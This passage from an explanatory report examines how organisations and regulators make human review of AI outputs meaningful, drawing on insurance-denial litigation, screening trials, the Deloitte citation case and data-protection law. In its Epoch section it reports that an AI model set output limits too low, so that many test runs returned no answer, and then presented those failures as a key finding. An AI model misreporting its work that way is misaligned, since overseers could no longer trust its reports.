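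Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. Doctors made the final decision to stop payment. In 2021 staff complained that patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics had lost coverage. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

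UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make such decisions under Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators may approve further care, but only doctors may deny it, and that doctors do so without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review a patient's case.

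If this is right, a coordinator has the formal authority to keep a patient in care longer than the algorithm predicts. But the former employees' account could also be true, because a target can discourage her from using that authority without taking it away. The rules about who may deny care can't show whether their account is true. Records of what happened to coordinators who approved longer stays would be better evidence.

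The plaintiffs may soon have such records. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and on its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). Only the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith remain, and Elkins postponed the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

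No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court asked both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the widely repeated 90 percent error rate for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit's complaint and counts only denials that patients appealed. Those denials are probably more likely to be wrong than the rest, so the figure does not establish the overall error rate. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On its figures, appeals reversed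 fewer than two denials in a thousand, so they could not have corrected many mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, people often blame the person closest to it, even if she had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea by saying that the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system rather than the person.

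The EDPS warns that the label "pilot error" can hide poor training, procedures or cockpit design. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. They made mistakes, which the EDPS attributes partly to reliance on automated systems they did not understand well enough. Dismissing a pilot for such mistakes would not improve the training or cockpit design for the next crew.

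Reviewers can still be at fault. If the employee has the rent account in front of her, eight minutes to read it and a working "Hold" button, but approves the letter without looking, she is responsible for the result. If her manager gives her 30 seconds and has forbidden her to hold letters, he bears most of the responsibility.

The association should therefore assign each intervention to someone who can carry it out. The employee can be responsible for holding and correcting letters, a duty manager for halting the tool, and the person who runs the tool for repairing it. Managers who set targets should be responsible for the pressure those targets create. They can reduce it by not penalising the employee for time spent on justified holds. They still have to check which holds were justified, because some overrides make results worse.

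After a failure, an investigator needs to know what the reviewer saw, how long she had and which controls worked. Testing the controls before anything goes wrong also helps. If the duty manager goes home at six and nobody else may halt the tool, the association shouldn't let it send letters at night.

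## When does an output need an independent expert?

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can approve a dangerous output even with the right records, enough time and a working "Hold" button. In an independent expert review, the output is inspected by someone who is qualified in the subject, did not produce the output and gains nothing from its approval. Few organisations can afford this for every output, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to send to an expert.

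### Three questions

- How bad would an error be?
- Could anyone undo it?
- Could a non-expert notice it?

An independent expert should inspect an output before it takes effect if an error could do serious harm, nobody could fully undo that harm, and a non-expert would probably miss the error. If the harm is serious but reversible, the expert can inspect the output afterwards, as long as there is still time to reverse the harm. An ordinary reviewer is enough if she can catch the error using the records she has.

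| Output | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Would a non-expert notice? | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | Someone prepares the wrong document | Yes, with a correction | Yes, if she was there | A participant |
| Dosing recommendation | Poisoning, or an illness left untreated | Often not | Rarely | A pharmacist or doctor, before the first dose |
| Structural calculation | A floor collapses | Only before building starts | Rarely | A structural engineer, before building starts |

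An employee could lose her job because of an error in the summary of a disciplinary hearing. But the people who were in the room are the best judges of what anyone said, so both sides should check the summary, and an outside expert would add little.

Suppose an AI tool recommends a dose for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, and the drug requires 15 milligrams per kilogram. Based on weight, the dose should be 300 milligrams. If the tool takes the weight from a field in pounds, it multiplies 15 by 44 and recommends 660 milligrams. The number would look plausible to a parent, but a pharmacist who knows the usual range for a child of that size would probably question it. She might also know that even 300 milligrams is too much for this child because his kidneys clear the drug slowly, which nobody could discover by repeating the multiplication.

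For the structural calculation, suppose the housing association wants to remove a wall in Elm Court and put in a steel beam. If the beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of *w* per metre over a span of *L* metres, the largest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is

*w* × *L*² / 8

With a span of 4 metres and a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, this comes to 40 kilonewton-metres. If the tool leaves out the floor above and uses a load of 12, it gets 24, and the association buys a beam with three fifths of the strength it needs. The employee can measure the span and check the arithmetic, but both will be right. To find the error, she would have to know which parts of the building rest on that wall. Safety margins might hide the error until a tenant upstairs adds a heavy load, such as a room full of bookshelves.

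An organisation can also put the three questions into numbers. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, an error would cost *L*, and the expert would catch a share *d* of the errors that an ordinary reviewer misses and lets through. If *p* counts only those remaining errors, a fee of *F* is worth paying when

*F* < *p* × *d* × *L*

If one beam calculation in 200 still has a serious error, the engineer catches 80 percent of these errors, and replacing a beam costs £150,000, her check saves an average of £600 per calculation and is worth a fee of £400. If one meeting summary in 20 has an error that costs £20 to fix, an expert with the same catch rate would save an average of 80 pence per summary. The beam figure leaves out the risk to people's lives, and including it would make the case for the engineer much stronger.

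Non-experts find it hard to judge whether they could notice an error, because they don't know what they are missing. The Government of British Columbia tells its staff to consult subject-matter experts if an output feels biased. This is good advice for problems that staff notice, but the 12 in the beam calculation would not seem wrong to them. It is safer to have an expert decide in advance which types of output she needs to review, and to send her those outputs even when they look fine.

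### What expertise adds

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The 237-page report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

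Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors in Deloitte's report. He read a passage that credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book and immediately suspected that an AI had made it up. He alerted the media, and in October the department replaced the report. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, and it removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

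Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Newsday (2025) puts the total fee at 440,000 Australian dollars. Senator Barbara Pocock said Deloitte should repay all of it.

Anyone with a library catalogue could have shown that the book did not exist. But someone who doesn't know Crawford's work has no reason to doubt that reference more than any other, so she would have to look up all of them. Rudge knew Crawford's work, so he could tell which one to doubt without spending extra time.

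Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the firm had an interest in saying so, and a reader needs expertise to judge whether an argument about welfare law still holds without some of its sources. Even when a report comes from experts, one of them may not have checked it. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* notes that the government had commissioned an "independent assurance review", so Deloitte was itself supposed to be the independent expert.

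Experts also know what good work would have contained, so they can notice omissions, which are harder to spot than an invented book. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that staff at the research group Epoch AI graded six recent AI models on tasks from their own jobs, and that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The two models that top Epoch's index of benchmark results have roughly the same score on it, but the staff gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An employer could therefore have learned little from the benchmark scores about how much of the work someone would have to redo.

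*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of such an error from an earlier round in October, which used slightly older models. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who had never run such an experiment might well have taken this for an interesting result.

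Experts who know a task well can tell when it no longer needs them, even if they might have a reason to judge strictly. The graders were judging software that might one day replace them, yet Epoch had dropped a chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### What independence adds

An independent expert has no stake in whether the output is approved and forms a judgment without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. Cigna's doctors were qualified, but they worked for the company that would have had to pay the claims. The Chief Crown Prosecutor who confirmed a decision containing an invented case had no obvious reason to want the case to be real, but started from a colleague's record, which makes anchoring likely.

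In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram separately and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). If either gives a 2 or higher, radiologists meet to discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back. Radiologists discussed 7.2 percent of examinations this way in 2024. Either radiologist can therefore raise a suspicion without having to contradict a colleague.

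A second reviewer helps less if she misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each catches 70 percent of errors, so the first misses 30 out of 100. The second catches 21 of those 30 if their misses are independent, but none if they both miss the same errors.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Errors that get past both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 70% (independent) | 9 |
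| 50% | 15 |
| 20% | 24 |
| 0% (the same misses) | 30 |

Reviewers with different expertise can together miss even fewer than 9 errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors are legal and 30 are arithmetical. If a lawyer misses only the arithmetical errors and an accountant misses only the legal ones, each catches 70 and together they catch all 100. A second lawyer who catches more errors than the accountant could still add less, because the first lawyer would already have caught most of them.

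Keeping reviewers apart removes one reason for shared misses, but some errors are hard for anyone to spot. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from Germany's screening programme, which detected about 70 percent of cancers from 2011 to 2016 even though two people read each mammogram. If the two readers' misses had been independent, each reader would have caught only about 45 percent. That seems too low for trained radiologists, so they probably missed many of the same cancers. The inference is loose because some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet, and readers can also dismiss a real cancer after discussing it.

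An AI system can serve as the independent reader if the people don't see its answer. The same paper describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which software read each mammogram without showing the two radiologists its result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to the meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists and the software together did better than the usual two radiologists.

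Having an AI model review its own work is riskier than having an independent reviewer do it. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a second copy of the same model may be biased toward approving the output.

### Sending experts where the risk is

In 2021 and 2022, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether every mammogram needs two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). For half of the women, two radiologists read each examination without AI, as is standard. For the other half, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 percent that scored 10.

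The software also marked suspicious spots on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were supposed to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
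| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The final results appeared in the Lancet in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also counts cancers diagnosed between screenings, which shows how many the screening had missed. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Cancers between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

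This is strong evidence that a hospital can remove the second expert from most cases without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence that the risk scores alone produced the improvement. The AI group had the scores, the marks and a different number of readers, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists look harder at high-risk examinations and be less likely to call healthy women back after low-risk ones. They call this influence a "beneficial bias".

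The software flagged about the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, and the radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9 percent of the women, so they were not simply following the software. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience and read over 5,000 examinations a year, so a hospital with less experienced staff might not get the same result.

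An expert also read every examination in the trial, including those with the lowest scores. The trial therefore supports giving risky cases more expert attention, but it did not test giving the rest none. The housing association could copy the arrangement by having an employee check every letter and a lawyer also check those that threaten eviction. The Swedish result would not support having the lawyer check those letters and sending the others unread.

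The number of readings fell by 44 percent, but hospitals would save less time than this suggests. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if AI replaced one of the two readers for every mammogram in Norway, total reading time would halve, but this would free only 4.5 percent of breast radiologists' working time. A reading takes a median of 25 seconds, and radiologists spend most of their day on other work. If the share of women called back rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI had saved.

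### Laws that require a qualified or second reviewer

Since January 2025, California has required qualified review of health insurance denials that involve AI. *California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024) prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The tool also may not base its determination solely on data about a group of people.

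Insurers don't need a physician to approve care. This fits the decision rule, because a wrong denial can cost the patient her health.

Requiring a licensed reviewer would not have been enough to help Cigna's patients, since doctors signed their denials. California's law also requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Yoo and Harned note in *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* that the law also appears to cover reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna's took place. When an insurer tells a doctor about a denial, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. However, that person may still be the insurer's employee, so the law does more to ensure expertise than independence.

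The EU's AI Act requires two reviewers for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to end in an arrest or a refusal at the border, so by the decision rule they need the second person most. Urgency is the best argument for the exception, but it justifies only a narrower one. If police have a few minutes to find a kidnapped child, for instance, they could be allowed to act first and verify the match as soon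 as they can.

Adding a second reviewer may also help less than expected. A system that compares a face with a million others will find the stranger who looks most like it, so both reviewers get an unusually difficult pair of photographs. If the resemblance fools one of them, it may well fool the other.

### Scarcity, delay and bias

There aren't enough experts to check every output. Hovda and colleagues report a shortage of breast radiologists in Norway and in Europe, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that several countries find it difficult to keep two readers per mammogram. Sorting by risk helps, but an organisation can also have its experts prepare references that help everyone else spot errors. A housing lawyer could spend a day listing the court decisions that the letter tool may cite and what each one establishes. The employee could then see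 that the decision in Mrs Marsh's letter isn't on the list. Similarly, an engineer could draw up a table of beams for standard openings and review only the unusual openings.

Experts can sometimes evaluate a system before anyone uses it. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, which met the targets set in advance with the US regulator. It would have wrongly cleared about one in eight patients with the disease. That error rate may be acceptable where the alternative is no screening, but less so where a specialist is available.

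Waiting for an expert can also cause harm. In California, insurers normally have five business days to decide on a request for care, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to her health. If an insurer needs an expert reviewer and will miss the deadline, it must say which expert it is consulting and when it expects to decide. It also can't cut off care already under way until the treating doctor has agreed to a plan for what comes next. When a patient needs a drug within minutes, the doctor has to act alone, but a pharmacist can still check the dose before the nurse gives it a second time.

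Experts are also subject to automation bias, and even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. An expert who reads the AI's answer of "660 milligrams" and then considers whether it seems reasonable is therefore not judging the dose fully independently. If the task is short, she can work out the dose from the patient's chart without seeing the AI's answer, and a colleague can look into the case if the two doses differ. Redoing a 237-page report to check it is impractical, so for an output of that length, the expert can check the few claims on which the conclusion depends against the original sources.

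## How can regulators and organisations tell whether review is real?

Regulators mostly examine the conditions under which a reviewer works, such as her authority and when she sees a decision. An organisation can also measure how many errors she catches and how many she introduces. The legal tests come mainly from data protection law, which treats a decision differently if a person really took part in it.

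Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea of limiting fully automated decisions to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. Its best-known form today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Typical examples are a scoring model refusing a loan and fraud software blocking a driver's account.

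An organisation may take a solely automated decision of this kind only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. But if an employee properly reviews each decision first, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer, even one who approves decisions without examining them.

### The five British criteria

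On 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom replaced Article 22 in its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under the new text, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define meaningful involvement, but it allowed a minister to specify cases that do or don't count.

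The country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed a fuller test on 31 March 2026. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
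- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, while it can still be changed. The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough, as they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

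Two of the ICO's examples show what counts as meaningful human involvement. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager is meaningfully involved because they look at the data and decide to issue a warning. In the second, a bank's system sets credit limits by itself, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. That review doesn't count as meaningful involvement because the decision has already taken effect.

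These criteria largely match the conditions of causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. They don't mention time, though the last criterion implies it, since nobody can take a patient's history into account in 1.2 seconds. An organisation that wants to pass the test with little effort may not conclude that its reviewers need enough time.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation on it closed in May, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". The ICO's 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), describes the guidance as forthcoming. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a code of practice with more legal weight should follow in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

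### Recruiters who only glance

The ICO has compared its test with what employers do. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools, many of which score each candidate's suitability. Most employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concludes that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

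In one case study, a tool rates candidates "red", "amber" or "green", and a manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the manager made them herself and had the evidence and authority to decide otherwise.

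The same process can therefore include a real review for some candidates but not others. The candidates who most needed a reviewer to question their score were the least likely to get one. In the ICO's contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also consult CVs, and then makes each decision.

The findings can't show how common the problem is. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the employers volunteered, and those with the most to hide may not have taken part. The ICO also mentions a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely. The survey comes from Zinc, which sells background checks, so it is not a neutral source.

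An employer that fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law. It can involve a person properly in every decision, or accept that its decisions are automated and provide safeguards. If it chooses the second option, it must tell candidates about the decisions, let them make their case, give them access to a person who can intervene, and let them contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

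An openly automated rejection with a working appeal might protect a candidate better than one that a manager has approved without real review, because the manager's approval hides the need for an appeal. But appeals help only people who use them, and Cigna expected just 5 percent of its patients to appeal.

### What courts have looked for

European regulators adopted guidelines on Article 22 in 2017. Their test, quoted in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), is whether the human intervention is meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

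Uber replied that a team of its staff had reviewed the decisions, but it could not show what difference they made. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court was not persuaded that this review was more than symbolic. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, interprets the ruling to mean that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

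A later case against Uber raised the simpler question of whether anyone took part at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator, passed on complaints from 171 drivers and worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

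Uber has appealed. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The Dutch authority says computers permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Records of who reviewed each deactivation, and when, would be the obvious way to settle the disagreement.

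In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores but left banks to grant or refuse loans, so it could argue that it made no decisions itself. A low score led to a refusal almost every time. Adding a bank employee at the end of such a process does not necessarily stop the score from counting as an automated decision.

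People outside the organisation rarely see any of this. In February 2025 the same court ruled, in case C-203/22, that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person. If it claims they are trade secrets, it must submit that claim to an authority or a court, as Rijo explains. An applicant can use this right to find out how a score affected her, but will still struggle to find out whether the employee who signed the refusal read her file.

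### The AI Act and California

The AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems whether or not their decisions are fully automated. Under Article 14, companies that build such systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The person must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. (The Act's requirement of two reviewers for biometric matches is an addition to these general duties.)

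None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

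If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. An employer who buys a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying, although the GDPR still would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. Under the rules, human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

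| Law | What the reviewer needs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement that is more than a token gesture | Since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful" involvement, with five criteria in draft | Since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Understanding, analysis of all relevant information, authority | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support and a system she can stop | From December 2027 or later |

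California's definition is the clearest of these because it requires the reviewer to analyse the output, not just be able to. The AI Act sets stricter requirements for the system itself. A hiring manager who only glances at the red candidates would have trouble meeting any of the tests.

No law in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The participants who classified heart sounds in the study by Schlicker and colleagues would have met most of the criteria, but they accepted many of the AI's errors. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes has to test them.

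### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. Anthropic's study of approval prompts was also this kind of test.

The housing association could write 40 letters to invented tenants, put one realistic mistake in each, and add two a day to the reviewers' queue for four weeks. It should tell the reviewers that some letters are tests but not which ones. Software has to hold back the test letters even if a reviewer approves them, so that none reaches a real address or rent account.

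If the reviewers catch 30 of the 40, their estimated detection rate is 75 percent. With so few letters, luck plays a large part. For an observed rate *p* among *n* seeded errors, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the plausible range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 30 out of 40, the range is about 60 to 86 percent. The association therefore can't tell whether its reviewers miss two errors in five or one in seven. If they caught 300 out of 400, the range would narrow to between 71 and 79 percent.

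The kinds of error matter as much as their number:

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | 20 | 20 |
| Irrelevant court decision | 10 | 8 |
| Missing payment plan | 10 | 2 |

These reviewers also catch 30 of the 40 planted errors, but they rarely notice when a payment plan is missing. If such omissions make up 60 percent of the tool's real mistakes and the other two kinds 20 percent each, the reviewers catch only 48 percent of real mistakes. The test should therefore use the same mix of errors as was found in past letters. Even then, it can show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

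Planting too many errors makes reviewers look better than they are. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did, because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. If the association's reviewers check 180 letters a day and 3 percent are wrong, planting two more errors a day raises the share to about 4 percent, which should change their behaviour very little.

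An employer could test a hiring manager by giving an excellent invented candidate a red score. If she rejects the candidate without opening the candidate's answers, the employer has evidence that she is relying on the score. Giving a weak invented candidate a green score tests whether she questions good scores too.

Seeded errors work best alongside an audit of real outputs. An expert checks a random sample of approved letters from scratch, without knowing which ones a reviewer changed. This finds mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The ICO's objection to spot checks doesn't apply here, because a reviewer still checks every tenant's case and the audit only tests that review.

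### Review time and overrides

Organisations usually have two other measures already. Their software records how long each review took and whether the reviewer changed anything.

A short review time can prove that a review did not happen. If the quickest competent employee needs 90 seconds to open and read the rent account, an approval after ten seconds didn't include that check. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the check was done, because the reviewer may have been on the telephone. If a manager starts rewarding long reviews, employees will learn to keep the review window open for longer without checking more.

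Average review times can hide the pattern the ICO found. Suppose a hiring manager spends six minutes on each of 20 candidates scored green and five seconds on each of 80 scored red. Her average of 76 seconds might seem acceptable for a first selection. The employer has to compare the times by score to notice that four fifths of the candidates got almost no attention.

A low override rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate, and knowing how often the overrides were right only partly solves the problem. Three reviewers might each check 1,000 outputs and override 20 of them:

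| Reviewer | Wrong before review | Overrides that were right | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Inattentive | 200 | 20 of 20 | 180 |
| Guessing | 20 | 0 of 20 | 40 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2 percent. Checking what share of their overrides were correct would identify the guesser but not the inattentive reviewer, who overrides only the most obvious mistakes and misses nine in ten. Planting known errors among the outputs would quickly reveal her inattention. A high override rate is also ambiguous, since it may come from a bad system or from a reviewer who distrusts a good one.

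Someone has to check later whether overrides were right, ideally without knowing which version came from the AI. In some work, the outcome shows whether an override was right. If a bank employee overrules the system and grants a loan, the bank will learn whether the customer repays it, but if she refuses a loan that the system would have granted, the bank will never learn whether the customer would have repaid. Judging overrides by outcomes alone would therefore miss the loans she was wrong to refuse.

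### When review makes results worse

Regulators and organisations can combine these measures to calculate whether a review reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's detection rate, and *f* her false-correction rate, the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Assume for now that she correctly fixes every error she catches.

The errors that remain come from two places. She misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*). She also spoils a share *f* of the right ones, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

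*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and spoils 2 percent of correct outputs. If 50 of 1,000 letters are wrong, she repairs 30 and misses 20. She also spoils 19 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves 39 wrong letters, so the error rate falls from 5 to 3.9 percent.

Now suppose the association buys a better tool that gets only 10 letters in 1,000 wrong. The same reviewer repairs 6 of these and misses 4, but she also spoils about 20 of the 990 correct letters. That leaves about 24 wrong, so her review has raised the error rate from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. She is as good at her job as before, but the better tool gives her fewer wrong letters to repair and more correct ones that she might spoil.

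Review breaks even when the errors she repairs equal the errors she adds, so that *e* × *d* = (1 − *e*) × *f*. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

which is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2 percent. Below that rate, this reviewer does more harm than good, at least by the number of errors. If she properly repairs only 80 percent of the errors she catches, *d* effectively falls to 48 percent and the break-even point rises to 4 percent.

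The experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which 30 percent of the AI's answers were wrong, shows how much this can matter. The table takes the rejection rates of people who had the full article or the AI's explanation, counts every rejected right answer as an error, and applies the same rates to a much better AI:

| | AI wrong 30% of the time | AI wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 30% | 3% |
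| Review with full article | 14% | 10% |
| Review with AI explanation | 19% | 4% |

People reviewing the weaker AI did best when they had the full article. With the better AI, they would do best by not reviewing at all, and the group that reviewed less critically would do less damage. The results for the better AI were calculated rather than observed in an experiment, and people might reject fewer answers once they noticed that most were right. Still, a review that helped last year may not help after the AI is upgraded.

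An organisation can find out which side of the break-even point it is on without measuring all three rates. Review reduces the number of errors exactly when the reviewer repairs more outputs than she spoils, so the organisation can check a sample of her overrides and compare the two counts. In the example, 30 of the 49 changes were right at an error rate of 5 percent, but only 6 of about 26 were right at 1 percent. Checking a few dozen overrides is much less work than estimating *f* directly. Even if an auditor checks 200 correct letters and finds that the reviewer spoiled 4, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5 percent, which puts the break-even point between about 1.3 and 7.7 percent.

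Instead of abolishing the review, an organisation could have a colleague of the reviewer check each override before it takes effect. By the same calculation, if she reversed three quarters of the false corrections and none of the good ones, *f* would fall to 0.5 percent and the break-even point to 0.8 percent. Review would then help slightly even with the better tool, and she would have to check only about 26 letters in 1,000.

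### What the formula leaves out

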